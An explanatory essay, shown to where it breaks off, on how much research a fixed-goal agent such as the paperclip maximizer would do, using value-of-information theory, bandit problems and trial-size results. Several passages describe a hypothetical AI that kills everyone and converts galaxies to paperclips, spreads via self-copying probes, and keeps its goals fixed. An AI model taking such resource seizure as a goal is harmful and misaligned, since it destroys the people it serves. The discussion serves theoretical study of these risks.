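# Diminishing returns to science and engineering for an agent with a fixed goal

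## The question and what counts as an answer

An agent with a fixed goal does research because knowledge helps it reach that goal. Several writers on artificial intelligence have asked how much research such an agent would do, and for how long. Their usual example is a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. At the start it knows little about how to turn planets and stars into paperclips, so it can gain a lot from physics, chemistry and engineering. Later it may know a method so close to the best one that it would get more paperclips by using its resources to make them than by studying further. Some writers expect its research to dwindle from that point. Others expect it to continue, because knowledge is always useful or because the universe may still hold undiscovered dangers and opportunities.

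Nobody can settle this question by experiment, so the arguments rest on decision theory, the known physical limits on matter and energy, and the history of human research.

### An agent that wants one thing

An agent, in this literature, is anything that picks its actions by what it expects them to bring about. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* builds one from four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and a set of probabilities that link each action to the outcomes. To score an action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

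EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*)

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. In Yudkowsky's example, a man's sister has pneumonia. Her survival counts as 1 and her death as 0. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so giving her penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. He gives her the penicillin.

Her survival is his terminal goal, something he wants for its own sake. The penicillin has instrumental value, which a thing has only because it helps to reach a terminal goal. In the formula, that value comes entirely from the probabilities. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, though his terminal goal would be the same. Yudkowsky illustrates the same point with someone who wants chocolate and pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket, then puts them back after hearing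 on the radio that the supermarket's chocolate is gone.

An agent whose terminal goal does not include knowledge values a discovery only for how much it adds to the expected success of that goal. Once the agent expects the next experiment to add nothing, it has no reason to run it.

The standard example of such an agent is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only terminal goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* traces the idea to a mailing list on which Yudkowsky wrote. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gave an early published version, in which the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The example was meant to show that great intelligence can serve a goal that people find worthless, a claim that Bostrom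 named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Paperclips suited this purpose because hardly anyone has feelings about them or would build such a machine. There is some disagreement about how a machine might come to have such a goal, which is why the name changed to "squiggle", but this doesn't affect how much research the machine would do afterwards.

The paperclip maximizer is a useful example here because its goal doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. It does science only to make more paperclips. In the Alignment Forum's entry, it also raises its own intelligence only because a more intelligent agent would make more paperclips.

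### Yudkowsky's prediction

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) contains the first clear statement of how such an agent's research would develop. Yudkowsky mainly argues that people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, and that a future without this taste would lose most of its worth. He also anticipates the objection that every rational agent will sometimes tire of what it is doing and look for something new, because it has to balance trying things to learn which is best (exploration) against using the best one known so far (exploitation).

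Yudkowsky used the paperclip maximizer to answer no. The maximizer would put some of its resources into researching better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips, and the rest into harvesting and making, though the making might not begin until after a long period of harvesting. At every moment it would use the best method it had found so far, repeatedly and without tedium. Early on, it would spend much of its effort on research, because a better method improves all the work that comes after. As the expected gains from further research shrank, it would do less research and produce more. Later sections call this lasting decline in research the taper.

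Part of this prediction is nearly true by definition, because an agent that values research only for what it yields will drop research that yields too little. Whether research would stop yielding enough, and how soon, is a question of physics and engineering, and the essay contains no figures for it. One reader commented on the essay that boredom is useful to any efficient searcher, and that Yudkowsky's machine escapes it only because it has run out of things to search. On that view, much of the disagreement is about how large the search is.

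### Science as a consolation

The question matters outside decision theory because some people hope that science will outlive humanity. The Nation (2026) reports that Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, regards digital life as a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, is among those who would let advanced artificial life loose and accept the result if it surpassed us.

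Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) replies to people who hold this view by describing two scenarios. In the hopeful one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy and still have scientific and philosophical questions, though these are far beyond us. In the grim one, a paperclip maximizer without consciousness kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips. It makes no art, has no interest in philosophy, and does scientific research only to improve its paperclip technology. Alexander expects something in between, and says he could call it catastrophic or basically fine depending on which features it took from each.

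He then goes through the features, including curiosity. He thinks an agent with any goal would share some human pursuits. Even a paperclip maximizer "will want to study physics", if only to build better machines for its purpose. Ruthless optimization for a single goal might remove others, such as art, which may exist because humans need to impress one another, and music, which may be an accident of how the brain is built.

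Alexander's line about physics gives a reason why the machine would study physics at all, but doesn't say how much it would study or when it would finish. He and Yudkowsky agree on the motive for research, and since the line doesn't forecast endless science, it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky. Alexander's story is grim even though it already includes research, so he evidently doesn't think the research redeems it.

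Anyone who hopes to take comfort in a paperclip maximizer's science needs to specify what they are hoping for. They might be satisfied if someone eventually discovers the deep laws of nature, or they might want inquiry to continue forever or to remain one of the main activities in the universe. A given machine could fulfill one of these hopes but not the others. Someone who values the love of knowledge, rather than knowledge itself, would find no comfort in this machine however much physics it did.

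### Share, amount and duration

These hopes correspond to three different measures of research, and much of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

The stock is all the matter and energy that the agent can ever reach, assumed here to be a round figure of 10^20 stars (a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each). The research share is the fraction of the stock that the agent uses for finding things out rather than for production. The absolute amount of research is the share multiplied by the stock. The duration of research is how long it continues at any level.

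An example shows how far apart they can lie. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), imagines an agent that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It cannot calculate the tastiest recipe in advance, so it has to bake and try. With a billion galaxies at its disposal, it might spend its first million years using up one entire galaxy on every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice. When the expected gain from yet another recipe had become negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. (This is a sudden switch, where Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer slows down by degrees.)

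A very small research share can still mean a lot of research. In this story the share is one billionth, but the agent explores for a million years, about 2,500 times as long as the four centuries since Galileo, and uses up a hundred billion stars in doing so.

The share can be even smaller than that while the amount stays enormous. Humanity currently uses about 2 × 10^13 watts for all purposes. Suppose, much too generously, that people had used energy at this rate for 400 years, all of it for science. The total would be about 2.5 × 10^23 joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 joules each second, so it emits that much in less than a thousandth of a second. Now suppose a paperclip maximizer with 10^20 stars sets aside one like the Sun for research and converts the rest. Its research share is one part in 10^20, but over the roughly ten billion years that such a star shines, its research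 has more than 10^20 times the energy of all human science.

However, energy measures what goes into research rather than what comes out. If the useful discoveries come early, most of that energy would achieve very little, and the exponent would be only a weak reason to hope for great discoveries.

The share also depends on whether one divides by what the machine controls at the time or by the whole stock, including the galaxies it has yet to reach. While it holds only one solar system, the machine might devote 99% of everything it controls to research for thousands of years, because a better method will be useful in all those galaxies. That effort would still be only about one part in 10^20 of the whole stock. The research share defined above is a fraction of the whole stock, whereas Yudkowsky's remark that a lot of resources would go into preparation "in the beginning" is about the fraction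 of what the machine controls at the time.

Research can also last a very long time while its share and amount stay trivial, as it would if a machine kept a single telescope running for as long as the stars burned. Bostrom's 2012 statement that the work of optimizing "might well continue indefinitely" in spite of steeply declining returns is therefore compatible with a taper, although it sounds like a denial of one. Research that declines forever without quite reaching zero would fit both that statement and Yudkowsky's prediction. Bostrom was also writing there about an agent that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet, and so has no better use for distant stars than to build computers and defences out of them. A paperclip maximizer could make paperclips out of them instead, so every star it uses for thinking is a star's worth of paperclips lost.

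"Science would dwindle" is therefore an incomplete answer. Science's share could dwindle without its duration doing so, and the amount could be vast either way. A complete answer has to specify its measure and its assumptions about the agent.

### The basic case

The estimate is easiest for one agent with no rivals, a stable goal and a finite stock.

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for an agent that has no serious rival and can decide everything on its own. It is uncertain whether the first very powerful AI would be one, though Bostrom called it quite possible in a 2003 paper. Assuming that the agent is a singleton matters because rivalry creates reasons for research that have little to do with the product. In an arms race, a weapon is worth inventing simply because the other side may invent it first, a reason that doesn't apply to a singleton.

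Bostrom also makes the case for a stable goal. An agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time, so if it wants paperclips now and expects that becoming a lover of physics would mean fewer of them, it will not choose to become one. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists circumstances in which an agent might still change its goals on purpose: to win the trust of others, to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about its goals, because it has a goal about its own goals, or because part of its goal takes too much space to store. None of these applies much to a paperclip maximizer without rivals. It has nobody to bargain with, its goal is not about its own goals, and "as many paperclips as possible" takes up very little memory. The argument covers only deliberate changes, so an agent might still drift into new goals without choosing to.

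The stock is finite because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Bostrom pictures self-copying probes spreading outward until the remaining galaxies recede too fast for any probe to catch. This limits how much a discovery can be worth, and the limit falls as production uses up the stock. A method that gets 1% more paperclips out of matter is worth as much as 10^18 extra stars if it arrives before production starts. If half the stock is already paperclips, the same method is worth half as much. Yudkowsky wondered in passing whether people tolerate repetition better as they age for the same reason, because they have less time left to use what they might learn.

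None of this is a forecast about real machines. Even the cheesecake story comes with a note that the preferences of actual AIs will probably be wildly complex. The basic case is a place to start because research can compete only with production in it.

From there, the estimate goes in this order:

1. Work out what one piece of research is worth to the agent, which is how much better it expects to do by deciding with the information than without it.
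2. Compare that with the cost, to find how much of the stock the agent should spend on research and when it should stop.
3. Ask how much physics is still unknown, and whether a manufacturer would need it.
4. Ask how far conversion, the turning of the stock into the product, can improve before it meets a ceiling, a limit of physics or logic that no further research can raise.
5. Ask the same about the agent's own intelligence, since a better mind makes every other kind of research cheaper.
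6. Add the rare events, dangers as well as windfalls, that could make research worth its cost after the routine improvements have run out.
7. Go back to the assumptions: reword the goal and see whether the result changes, and then ask whether the goal would really stay in charge of the research.

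## Working out what a piece of research is worth

For an agent like the paperclip maximizer, research can pay only by leading to a better decision. Decision theorists call the expected gain the value of information. The agent works out how well it expects to do if it learns the result first and then takes the best action, and subtracts how well it expects to do if it takes the best action now. With *e* for a possible result of the research and *a* for an action, the formula is

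VOI = Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) − max EU(*a*)

where "max" means the highest score that any available action gets, and the sum runs over all the possible results.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has a dependable method that would make 1 unit of paperclips from the whole stock. The machine has also thought of a new method, which has a 1% chance of working and making 1.5 units, and would otherwise make nothing. Without a test, the machine would stay with the old method, because the new one would make only 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 units on average. With a test, it would switch in the 1% of cases where the new method works and stay with the old one in the other 99%, for an expected output of 0.01 × 1.5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.005 units. The test is therefore worth 0.005 units, or 0.5% of what the old method would make.

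If the test uses up 0.1% of the stock (10^17 stars), the machine gives up 0.1% of its output for an expected gain of 0.5%, so it runs the test. Much later, it considers another project that would use the same share of the stock and has a 1% chance of raising output by 1%. The expected gain is only 0.01%, a tenth of the output it would give up, so the machine rejects the project. With a 1% chance of success and 0.1% of the stock used, a project has to promise a gain of about 10% to be worth doing. The formula doesn't include the depth of a discovery, so the rejected project might have led to a deeper one than the accepted project did.

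### Why free information never hurts

If the test were free, the machine could not expect to lose by running it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this for any ideal agent in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chances from the identity of its jockey alone, or from everything they know about the race. On one view of probability, both figures are correct relative to the evidence used, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the figure that uses more evidence. Good answered that the bettor can expect to do at least as well with it, and often better.

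The proof takes three steps:

1. Let *b* be the action that looks best now. Its present score is the average of the scores it would have after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result: EU(*b*) = Σ P(*e*) × EU(*b* | *e*).
2. Whatever the result, the agent can still choose *b* afterwards. The best action after learning *e* therefore scores at least as much as *b* does: max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ EU(*b* | *e*).
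3. Averaging over the results gives Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ EU(*b*). The left side is what the agent expects if it learns first, and the right side is what it expects if it acts now, so the value of information cannot be negative.

The two sides are equal when *b* would still be a best action after every possible result, and then the information is worth nothing. For instance, if the machine would dismantle a star in the same way whatever the star's age, measuring that age exactly has no value. Bostrom applies this to any information that will never affect any of the agent's decisions. Those decisions include what to study next, so many discoveries with no direct use in production can still be valuable by leading the machine to better experiments.

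Torsell mentions two forerunners of Good. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote a two-page proof that stayed unpublished in an archive until Brian Skyrms found it in 1986, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

The proof assumes that the agent will reason correctly after it learns the result, and that learning changes nothing except the agent's beliefs. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives cases where these assumptions are not enough or do not hold. In one, a reader who finds out the villain's name before opening a crime novel loses the suspense and would have been better off ignorant. In others, a predictor has filled some boxes with money according to what she expected the agent to do, and an agent that looks before choosing ends up with less. Wheeler describes the usual reply, which is that learning has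 a hidden drawback in such cases. This fits the crime novel, where the drawback is the lost suspense, but it fits the predictor less well. Neither case matters much here, because a paperclip maximizer has no suspense to lose and a singleton has no serious rival to set up the boxes. Such an agent's main reason to refuse information would be the resources needed to get it.

### Dividing effort between inquiries

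An agent usually has many things it could study, so it also has to compare projects. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out how to do this in his "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (1879). Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, writes that a case can be made that the Note is the first modern scientific research in economics, because of its method of argument, graphs and use of a ratio of marginal utilities.

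Peirce measured the progress of an inquiry by the shrinking of its "probable error", the margin of uncertainty around the result. He thought knowledge was useful because it saves wasted effort. An engineer who is unsure how much weight a bridge must carry has to build it stronger than necessary, and a better estimate saves some of the steel. On the cost side, he took the usual rule for independent observations, by which halving the error requires four times as many of them. Dividing the usefulness of a small improvement by its cost gives what Peirce called the economic urgency of an inquiry. If *r* is the remaining error, this is

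urgency = (*h*/*k*) × *r*⁴ / √(*a* + *r*²)

Here *h* reflects the value of the effort saved, *k* is the cost of this kind of investigation, and *a* is a constant that allows for uncertainty from other sources. Urgency falls with the third power of the error when *a* is small and with the fourth power when *a* is large. Halving the error therefore reduces the return on the next unit of spending to between an eighth and a sixteenth of what it was.

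Peirce's rule was to put everything into the most urgent inquiry until its urgency fell to that of the next one, and then to pursue both so that their urgency stayed equal. A promising new problem would therefore get all the effort at first. He used the same method to work out how to divide a fixed amount of time between swinging a reversible pendulum one way up and the other. He added that the theory holds for people seeking the truth, and that the economics are entirely different for those seeking personal distinction. A singleton has no colleagues from whom to seek recognition, so the theory may suit it better than it suits scientists.

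Peirce also saw falling returns in the history of science. William Wollaston had made great discoveries in chemistry with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while in Peirce's day a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could not find anything as interesting. This was poor evidence that science was running down, since researchers found radioactivity, the electron and the atomic nucleus over the next thirty-odd years. The formula describes returns within one question, and research as a whole can stay productive as long as new questions keep turning up. Peirce later advised that new money should go mainly to new fields, which would probably yield more, and for longer.

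The Note takes the total fund for research as given. Peirce's later *Economy of Research* begins to answer the separate question of how large that fund should be. As information on a subject becomes fuller, its value grows more and more slowly while its cost grows faster and faster, so there may be subjects on which it does not pay to get any information.

### When knowledge is not worth having

Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might want less knowledge. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and memory and processing to keep. An agent that can rely on expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. An agent may not even need consistent beliefs. If its probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that expects never to meet such a bookmaker might do better to save the effort of making its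 beliefs consistent.

Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example from nature. As a larva it swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. A paperclip maximizer could likewise turn its telescopes and laboratories into paperclips once it expected nothing more from them. The sea squirt can do without that part of its brain because life on one rock involves few decisions. But a machine still running factories in a billion galaxies would have to keep the knowledge they needed, even after it had stopped looking for more.

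Bostrom lists several reasons a singleton might also leave some technologies undeveloped. It might foresee no use for a technology, or expect developing it to take more resources than it would yield, especially if it cared much less about the distant future than about the present. Its goal might forbid some kinds of development, or it might have made a binding commitment not to pursue them. Finally, it might doubt its own stability. A world government, for example, might not develop inventions that would help rebels, or easily made weapons of mass destruction, in case it later collapsed.

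The value-of-information calculation already accounts for research that is useless or takes too many resources. A machine that wants only paperclips and has nobody to bargain with is unlikely to be bound by prohibitions or commitments. Doubts about the stability of its goal could matter more, because a machine spread over many galaxies would depend on distant copies of itself. If it thought some copies might drift into other goals, it would have a reason not to make discoveries they could use against it. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only how an agent's information affects that agent's own choice.

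### Discoveries that nobody can foresee

Some people object that nobody can do this calculation for pure research. When Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves in the 1880s, he saw no practical use for them, and an agent that counted only the uses it could foresee would have skipped the experiment. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It discusses a simpler case, in which someone digs in an odd patch of dirt purely out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. According to the objection, no calculation could have shown that digging was worthwhile.

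The supplement replies that people's sense of what deserves a look also comes from past cases. A strange squawking from the bathroom makes almost anyone very curious. A discolored patch of ground makes them a little curious, and waking up with a hand still attached to the wrist doesn't make them curious at all. Evolution shaped these reactions according to what had been useful to investigate. An agent that feels no curiosity could study the same record and form a general concept of information that proves valuable for reasons that weren't obvious beforehand. It could then adopt a policy of investigating every mysterious squawk, but discolored patches of ground only when digging takes little effort.

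This reply works because the formula needs only a probability of finding something useful and an estimate of how useful it would be, so the agent doesn't have to foresee what it will find. Suppose the machine has looked into 10,000 small anomalies for no particular reason, and three of them led to methods that raised output by 1%. If the next anomaly is like those, looking into it is worth 0.0003 × 1% of output, or three parts in a million. With a stock of 10^20 stars, the machine should be willing to spend up to 3 × 10^14 stars on it. An agent that did this calculation would do a great deal of pure research.

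The agent might even choose its pure research better than people do, because human curiosity is much older than science and evolution has not had time to adjust it. The supplement points out that people long accepted an angry Thor as the explanation for thunderstorms, and that students often find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it has far more practical value than the myth.

The research behind many famous surprises was also less blind than it looks. Hertz was testing James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 because a screen glowed unexpectedly while he was studying something else. Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen from the air was slightly denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds, which led to the discovery of argon. Peirce cited Rayleigh's measurement to show that the usefulness of small advances mostly declines but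 occasionally jumps, in a saw-shaped curve. A machine that followed up whatever its theories failed to predict would find many of the advances behind these jumps without knowing their uses in advance.

The value of further research is hard to estimate when past surprises are a poor guide to what remains. The machine's early surprises would have come from the places easiest to search, so the average over its whole record would overstate what was left. It could use the recent trend instead, but Peirce's remark about chemistry shows how a trend can mislead. For a region of physics it had never explored, it could count how often a first look at a new region had been useful, though it would have few cases to count and they might not resemble the new one.

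Suppose, for instance, that the machine has investigated a million anomalies of some new kind and found nothing useful. Under a rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace, it starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After a million failures, it puts the chance that the next attempt will succeed at about one in a million. If a success would raise output by 1%, it is still worth using up to a trillion stars to investigate the next anomaly. Now suppose the machine had started out 50% sure that there was nothing useful to find, and had otherwise used Laplace's assumption. The same million failures then reduce the chance of success to about one in a trillion, and the next anomaly is worth only a million stars. The two results differ only because the machine started with different beliefs.

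The reply therefore shows that a calculation could favor pure research, but not that the agent would do the right amount of it. Late in the agent's history, when the taper should begin, its record would be least informative and its starting assumptions would matter most. This doesn't favor human curiosity over calculation, though, because evolution also had only past cases to work with.

### Projects that pay only together

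An agent with good probabilities can still misjudge its projects by valuing them one at a time. Suppose one project might find a new alloy and another might find a way to shape it, and neither discovery is any use without the other. Each project uses 0.1% of the stock. If together they have a 1% chance of raising output by 50%, the pair is worth 0.5% and uses 0.2%, so the agent should do both. An agent that valued them separately would do neither. Valuing projects separately can also count the same gain twice. If two equally conclusive tests of a new method are each worth 0.5% alone, doing both is still worth only 0.5%.

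Another mistake is to reject a project without looking for a smaller first step. A project with a 1% chance of a 1% gain is not worth 0.1% of the stock. But suppose a pilot study could show for certain whether the project would succeed. If the pilot predicted success, which has a 1% chance of happening, the machine would run the project and gain 0.9% after subtracting the 0.1% spent on it. The pilot is therefore worth up to 0.009% of the stock, even though the project is not worth doing without it.

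The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found a more general reason not to judge research by small pieces. Their 1984 theorem, restated in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001), gives conditions under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value. If a larger amount does have value, returns must increase over some range, with each addition worth more than the one before.

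Choosing an alloy shows how this can happen. Say the machine is 90% sure that alloy A is better than alloy B, and it scores 1 for choosing the better alloy and 0 otherwise. It can buy a test to identify the better one. A test with 50% accuracy is a coin toss, so it is worth nothing. Tests with 70%, 80% or even 90% accuracy are also worth nothing, because even at 90%, a result in favor of B would only bring the machine to even odds. Above 90%, the test becomes valuable, and it is worth 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.1 at 100%.

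Radner and Stiglitz concluded that agents will not buy information in small quantities and will tend to specialize in what they study. Their theorem assumes, roughly, that the quality of the information rises smoothly from zero and that the agent's best decision does not jump in response to the first slight hint. It can fail for an agent that is indifferent between two actions. For example, if the machine were 50% sure of each alloy, any test better than a coin toss would be worth something.

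*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that the result also depends on how one measures an amount of information. If the agent always gets the most useful information of a given amount, even the first bit has some value and returns never increase, but if it gets the least useful, the first bit is almost always worthless. In the alloy example, a test that reliably gives a vague hint is worth nothing. A test that usually reveals nothing, but identifies the better alloy for certain one time in a hundred, is worth 0.001, because it prevents a wrong choice one time in a thousand.

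A very capable agent would fall into this trap less often than people do, because it would design its experiments to be decisive where it could. Where only weak evidence is available, it would have to estimate the value of a large program as a whole. A run of small experiments that changed no decision would not prove that further research was no longer worthwhile, because a much larger program might still change one. The increasing returns need not last, however. Chade and Schlee cite a result by Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith that the value of each further observation eventually falls, if information is measured by the number of independent observations.

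## How much to spend on research, and when to stop

A paperclip maximizer that could value every project correctly would still have to decide how much of its stock to spend on research in total. Doctors testing drugs and firms testing web pages face a similar choice, and statisticians and economists have worked out how to make it.

### The problem of the levers

The simplest version is the bandit problem. A player has a limited number of pulls to spread across several slot machines, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. Exploitation means playing the machine that looks best so far. Exploring another machine often gives up a payout now, but that machine may turn out to be better for the remaining pulls.

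*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, a Yale biostatistician who was thinking about medical treatments. The problem went unsolved for decades. The mathematician Peter Whittle recalled that during the Second World War someone suggested dropping it over Germany as sabotage, because it had worn out so many Allied analysts.

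When there are many pulls, a player loses few wins by having to learn which lever is better. Suppose there are two levers, each equally likely to have any payout probability from 0 to 1, and the player has 3,000 pulls. A player who knew the better lever from the start would win 2,000 times on average, and one who divided the pulls equally would win 1,500 times. Jacko calculates that the best strategy for a player who starts without that knowledge averages only about 5 fewer wins than the 2,000.

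Frank Kelly, another mathematician, described how the best strategy changes over time when the player cares somewhat less about later payouts. The player starts by gathering information about both levers, gradually does less of this, and eventually pulls the same lever every time. Yudkowsky predicts a similar pattern for the paperclip maximizer.

The supplement to If Anyone Builds It opens its cheesecake story with the problem of how much to devote to research. It says that an agent that values the number of cheesecakes, weighted by tastiness, would do best to use one galaxy in a billion to find the best recipe. This assumes that tastiness stays the same once learned and that the agent has no built-in dislike of repetition. The supplement also answers the worry that such an agent would stagnate technologically. While using up that galaxy, the agent would have explored every technology with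 the slightest chance of helping.

The story doesn't explain why the agent would use one galaxy rather than a single star or a thousand galaxies. How much it would use depends on how quickly the returns to research fall.

### Three curves of return

A simple model shows how much this matters. It is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true relation between research and output on this scale. Let *N* be the number of stars in the stock and *R* the number that the machine spends on research. The other *N* − *R* stars go into production, and each yields an amount *f*(*R*) that rises with research. Total output is

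(*N* − *R*) × *f*(*R*)

The machine should keep adding to its research until one more star would raise total output by only as much as that star would have yielded in production. The best *R* therefore satisfies

(*N* − *R*) × *f*′(*R*) = *f*(*R*)

where *f*′(*R*) is the extra yield per star from one more star of research.

Suppose first that the yield has a ceiling, which we can set at 1, and that research gradually closes the gap: *f*(*R*) = 1 − *aR*^(−*b*). Here *a* sets the size of the gap and *b* sets how fast it closes. When *N* is very large, the condition reduces to *R*^(1+*b*) ≈ *abN*, so the best budget is

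*R* ≈ (*abN*)^(1/(1+*b*))

With *a* = *b* = 1 and a stock of 10^20 stars, this gives 10^10 stars for research, or one in ten billion. At that point the method is within one part in 10^10 of perfection. Using another star for research would improve the yield by one part in 10^20. Over the whole stock, that adds one star's worth of paperclips, the same amount the research would use up.

If the yield instead grows with the logarithm of research, so that *f*(*R*) = ln *R*, the condition becomes *N*/*R* = 1 + ln *R*, and the research share is about 2.3%. If it grows as a power of research, *f*(*R*) = *R*^*g*, the share is *g*/(1 + *g*) whatever the size of the stock. For *g* = 0.1, doubling research raises the yield by about 7%, and the share is about 9%.

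| Yield per star | Best research budget from 10^20 stars | Research share | Share if the stock were 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: 1 − 1/*R* | 10^10 stars | one in ten billion | one in a hundred billion |
| Logarithm: ln *R* | 2.3 × 10^18 stars | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Power law: *R*^0.1 | 9.1 × 10^18 stars | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The research budget under logarithmic returns is more than 200 million times the budget when returns have a ceiling, while the power-law budget is only four times the logarithmic one. The size of the budget therefore depends mostly on whether returns have a ceiling. Having more resources also affects research differently in each case. With a ceiling, a machine with a hundred times as many stars would do ten times as much research, but the share of its resources spent on research would fall to a tenth of its previous level.

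Even with a ceiling, the best research budget depends on how quickly the machine approaches that ceiling. With *b* = 0.5 instead of 1, the best budget rises to about 10^13 stars. With *b* = 0.1, it is about 0.2% of the stock, which is closer to the logarithmic result than to the original one. The cheesecake agent's share of one billionth corresponds to *b* = 1 and *a* = 100, so research using 10,000 stars would already bring the cheesecakes within 1% of the best possible.

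The amount of research worth doing also depends on how high the yield can go. Suppose the yield follows the power law up to a ceiling. If the ceiling is 10 times the yield from one star of research, the machine reaches it after 10^10 stars of research. If the ceiling is 50 times that yield, the machine needs about 10^17 stars, or a tenth of a percent of the stock. A ceiling more than about 80 times that yield would make no difference, because the machine would stop research before reaching it. So anyone who expects research to take up several percent of the stock because returns follow this power law must believe that conversion can improve nearly eightyfold after the first star's worth of research.

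The numbers also depend on where the curve begins. The logarithmic model measures research in stars, so its curve starts at one star's worth. If the same slow growth began with the first kilogram, the share would be 0.9% instead of 2.3%.

The model leaves out time, so it can't be used to estimate how long the research would last. Under all three curves, however, the budget is finite and the machine eventually spends it.

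A machine on the ceiling curve would lose very little by doing too much research. If *a* = *b* = 1, spending a hundred times the best budget would use up about 10^12 stars, or one part in a hundred million of its stock. A slight doubt about the ceiling could therefore greatly change its plans. Suppose it is 99% sure of the ceiling curve, gives the power law the other 1%, and has to fix its budget in advance. Its best budget is then about 4% of the stock, because if the power law holds, that research would multiply its yield by more than 70.

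In practice the machine could adjust its research budget as it went. After using a thousand stars for research, it would have a yield of 0.999 under the ceiling curve and 2 under the power law, so it could tell which curve it was on. Uncertainty about the curve would lead it to use vast resources on research only if the two curves looked the same until very late.

### How large a trial should be

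The ceiling model has a close counterpart in medicine, which the statistician Theodore Colton studied in 1963. A fixed number of patients will need treatment, and doctors must choose between two drugs. They try each drug on an equal number of patients, then give everyone else the one that did better. A larger trial makes the choice more reliable, but it gives the worse drug to more people and leaves fewer to benefit from the result.

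Jacko reports a 2003 result by Cheng and colleagues for drugs that either work or fail in each patient, with every success rate equally likely beforehand. When the total number of patients *T* is large, the best trial has about √(2*T*) patients. As *T* grows from 10,000 to a million, the best trial grows from about 141 patients to about 1,414, but its share of all patients falls from 1.4% to 0.14%.

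The square root comes from how errors shrink as a trial grows. A trial with *n* patients will usually detect a difference between the drugs that is much larger than 1/√*n*, and will often miss a smaller one. The chance that the true difference is that small is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, and so is the harm per patient if the doctors choose wrongly. The expected loss per patient is the product of the two, so it is proportional to 1/*n*, which is the ceiling curve with *b* = 1.

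Companies run similar trials when they show two versions of a web page to some of their visitors and then use the better one for the rest. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, derived an exact formula for the best size of such a test, assuming bell-shaped distributions. The number of visitors in each group is never more than

√*N* × *s*/(2*σ*)

where *N* is the total number of visitors, *s* is how much individual responses vary and *σ* is how much one page typically differs from another in quality. Noisy responses call for a larger test, and large differences between pages call for a smaller one.

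They estimated these quantities from 2,101 past website tests. For a site expecting 100,000 visitors, the best test shows each page to 2,284 people. The company then picks the worse page 10% of the time, but still gets about 91% of the gain over a random choice that it would have made by knowing the better page from the start. A conventional significance test would need 18,468 people in each group and would reduce the error rate to 3.6%, but the company would get 476 fewer clicks.

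The significance test does worse because it is designed to avoid detecting a difference that isn't there, and the company loses nothing by that mistake when the two pages are equally good. A paperclip maximizer would likewise tolerate uncertainty that a scientist would want to remove. If two methods were nearly equal, it might never find out which was better, since the answer would be worth less than the matter needed to get it.

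Feit and Berman also compared their single test with an adaptive strategy, which keeps adjusting how often it shows each page as results come in. The adaptive strategy fell 0.03% short of what a company with perfect knowledge would achieve, and the single test fell 0.22% short. An agent that stopped research all at once could do almost as well as one that slowed down gradually. They also calculated that making a test too large does less harm than making it too small by the same number of people, so an agent that is unsure how much to spend should lean toward spending more.

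### When to stop searching

In most research, unlike in these trials, the agent has many possible methods to investigate and can decide what to do next after each result. Weitzman (1979) solved a problem of this kind in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. She knows how likely each possible prize is in each box, and she must pay a fee to open one. She can stop whenever she likes, but she can keep only the best prize she has found.

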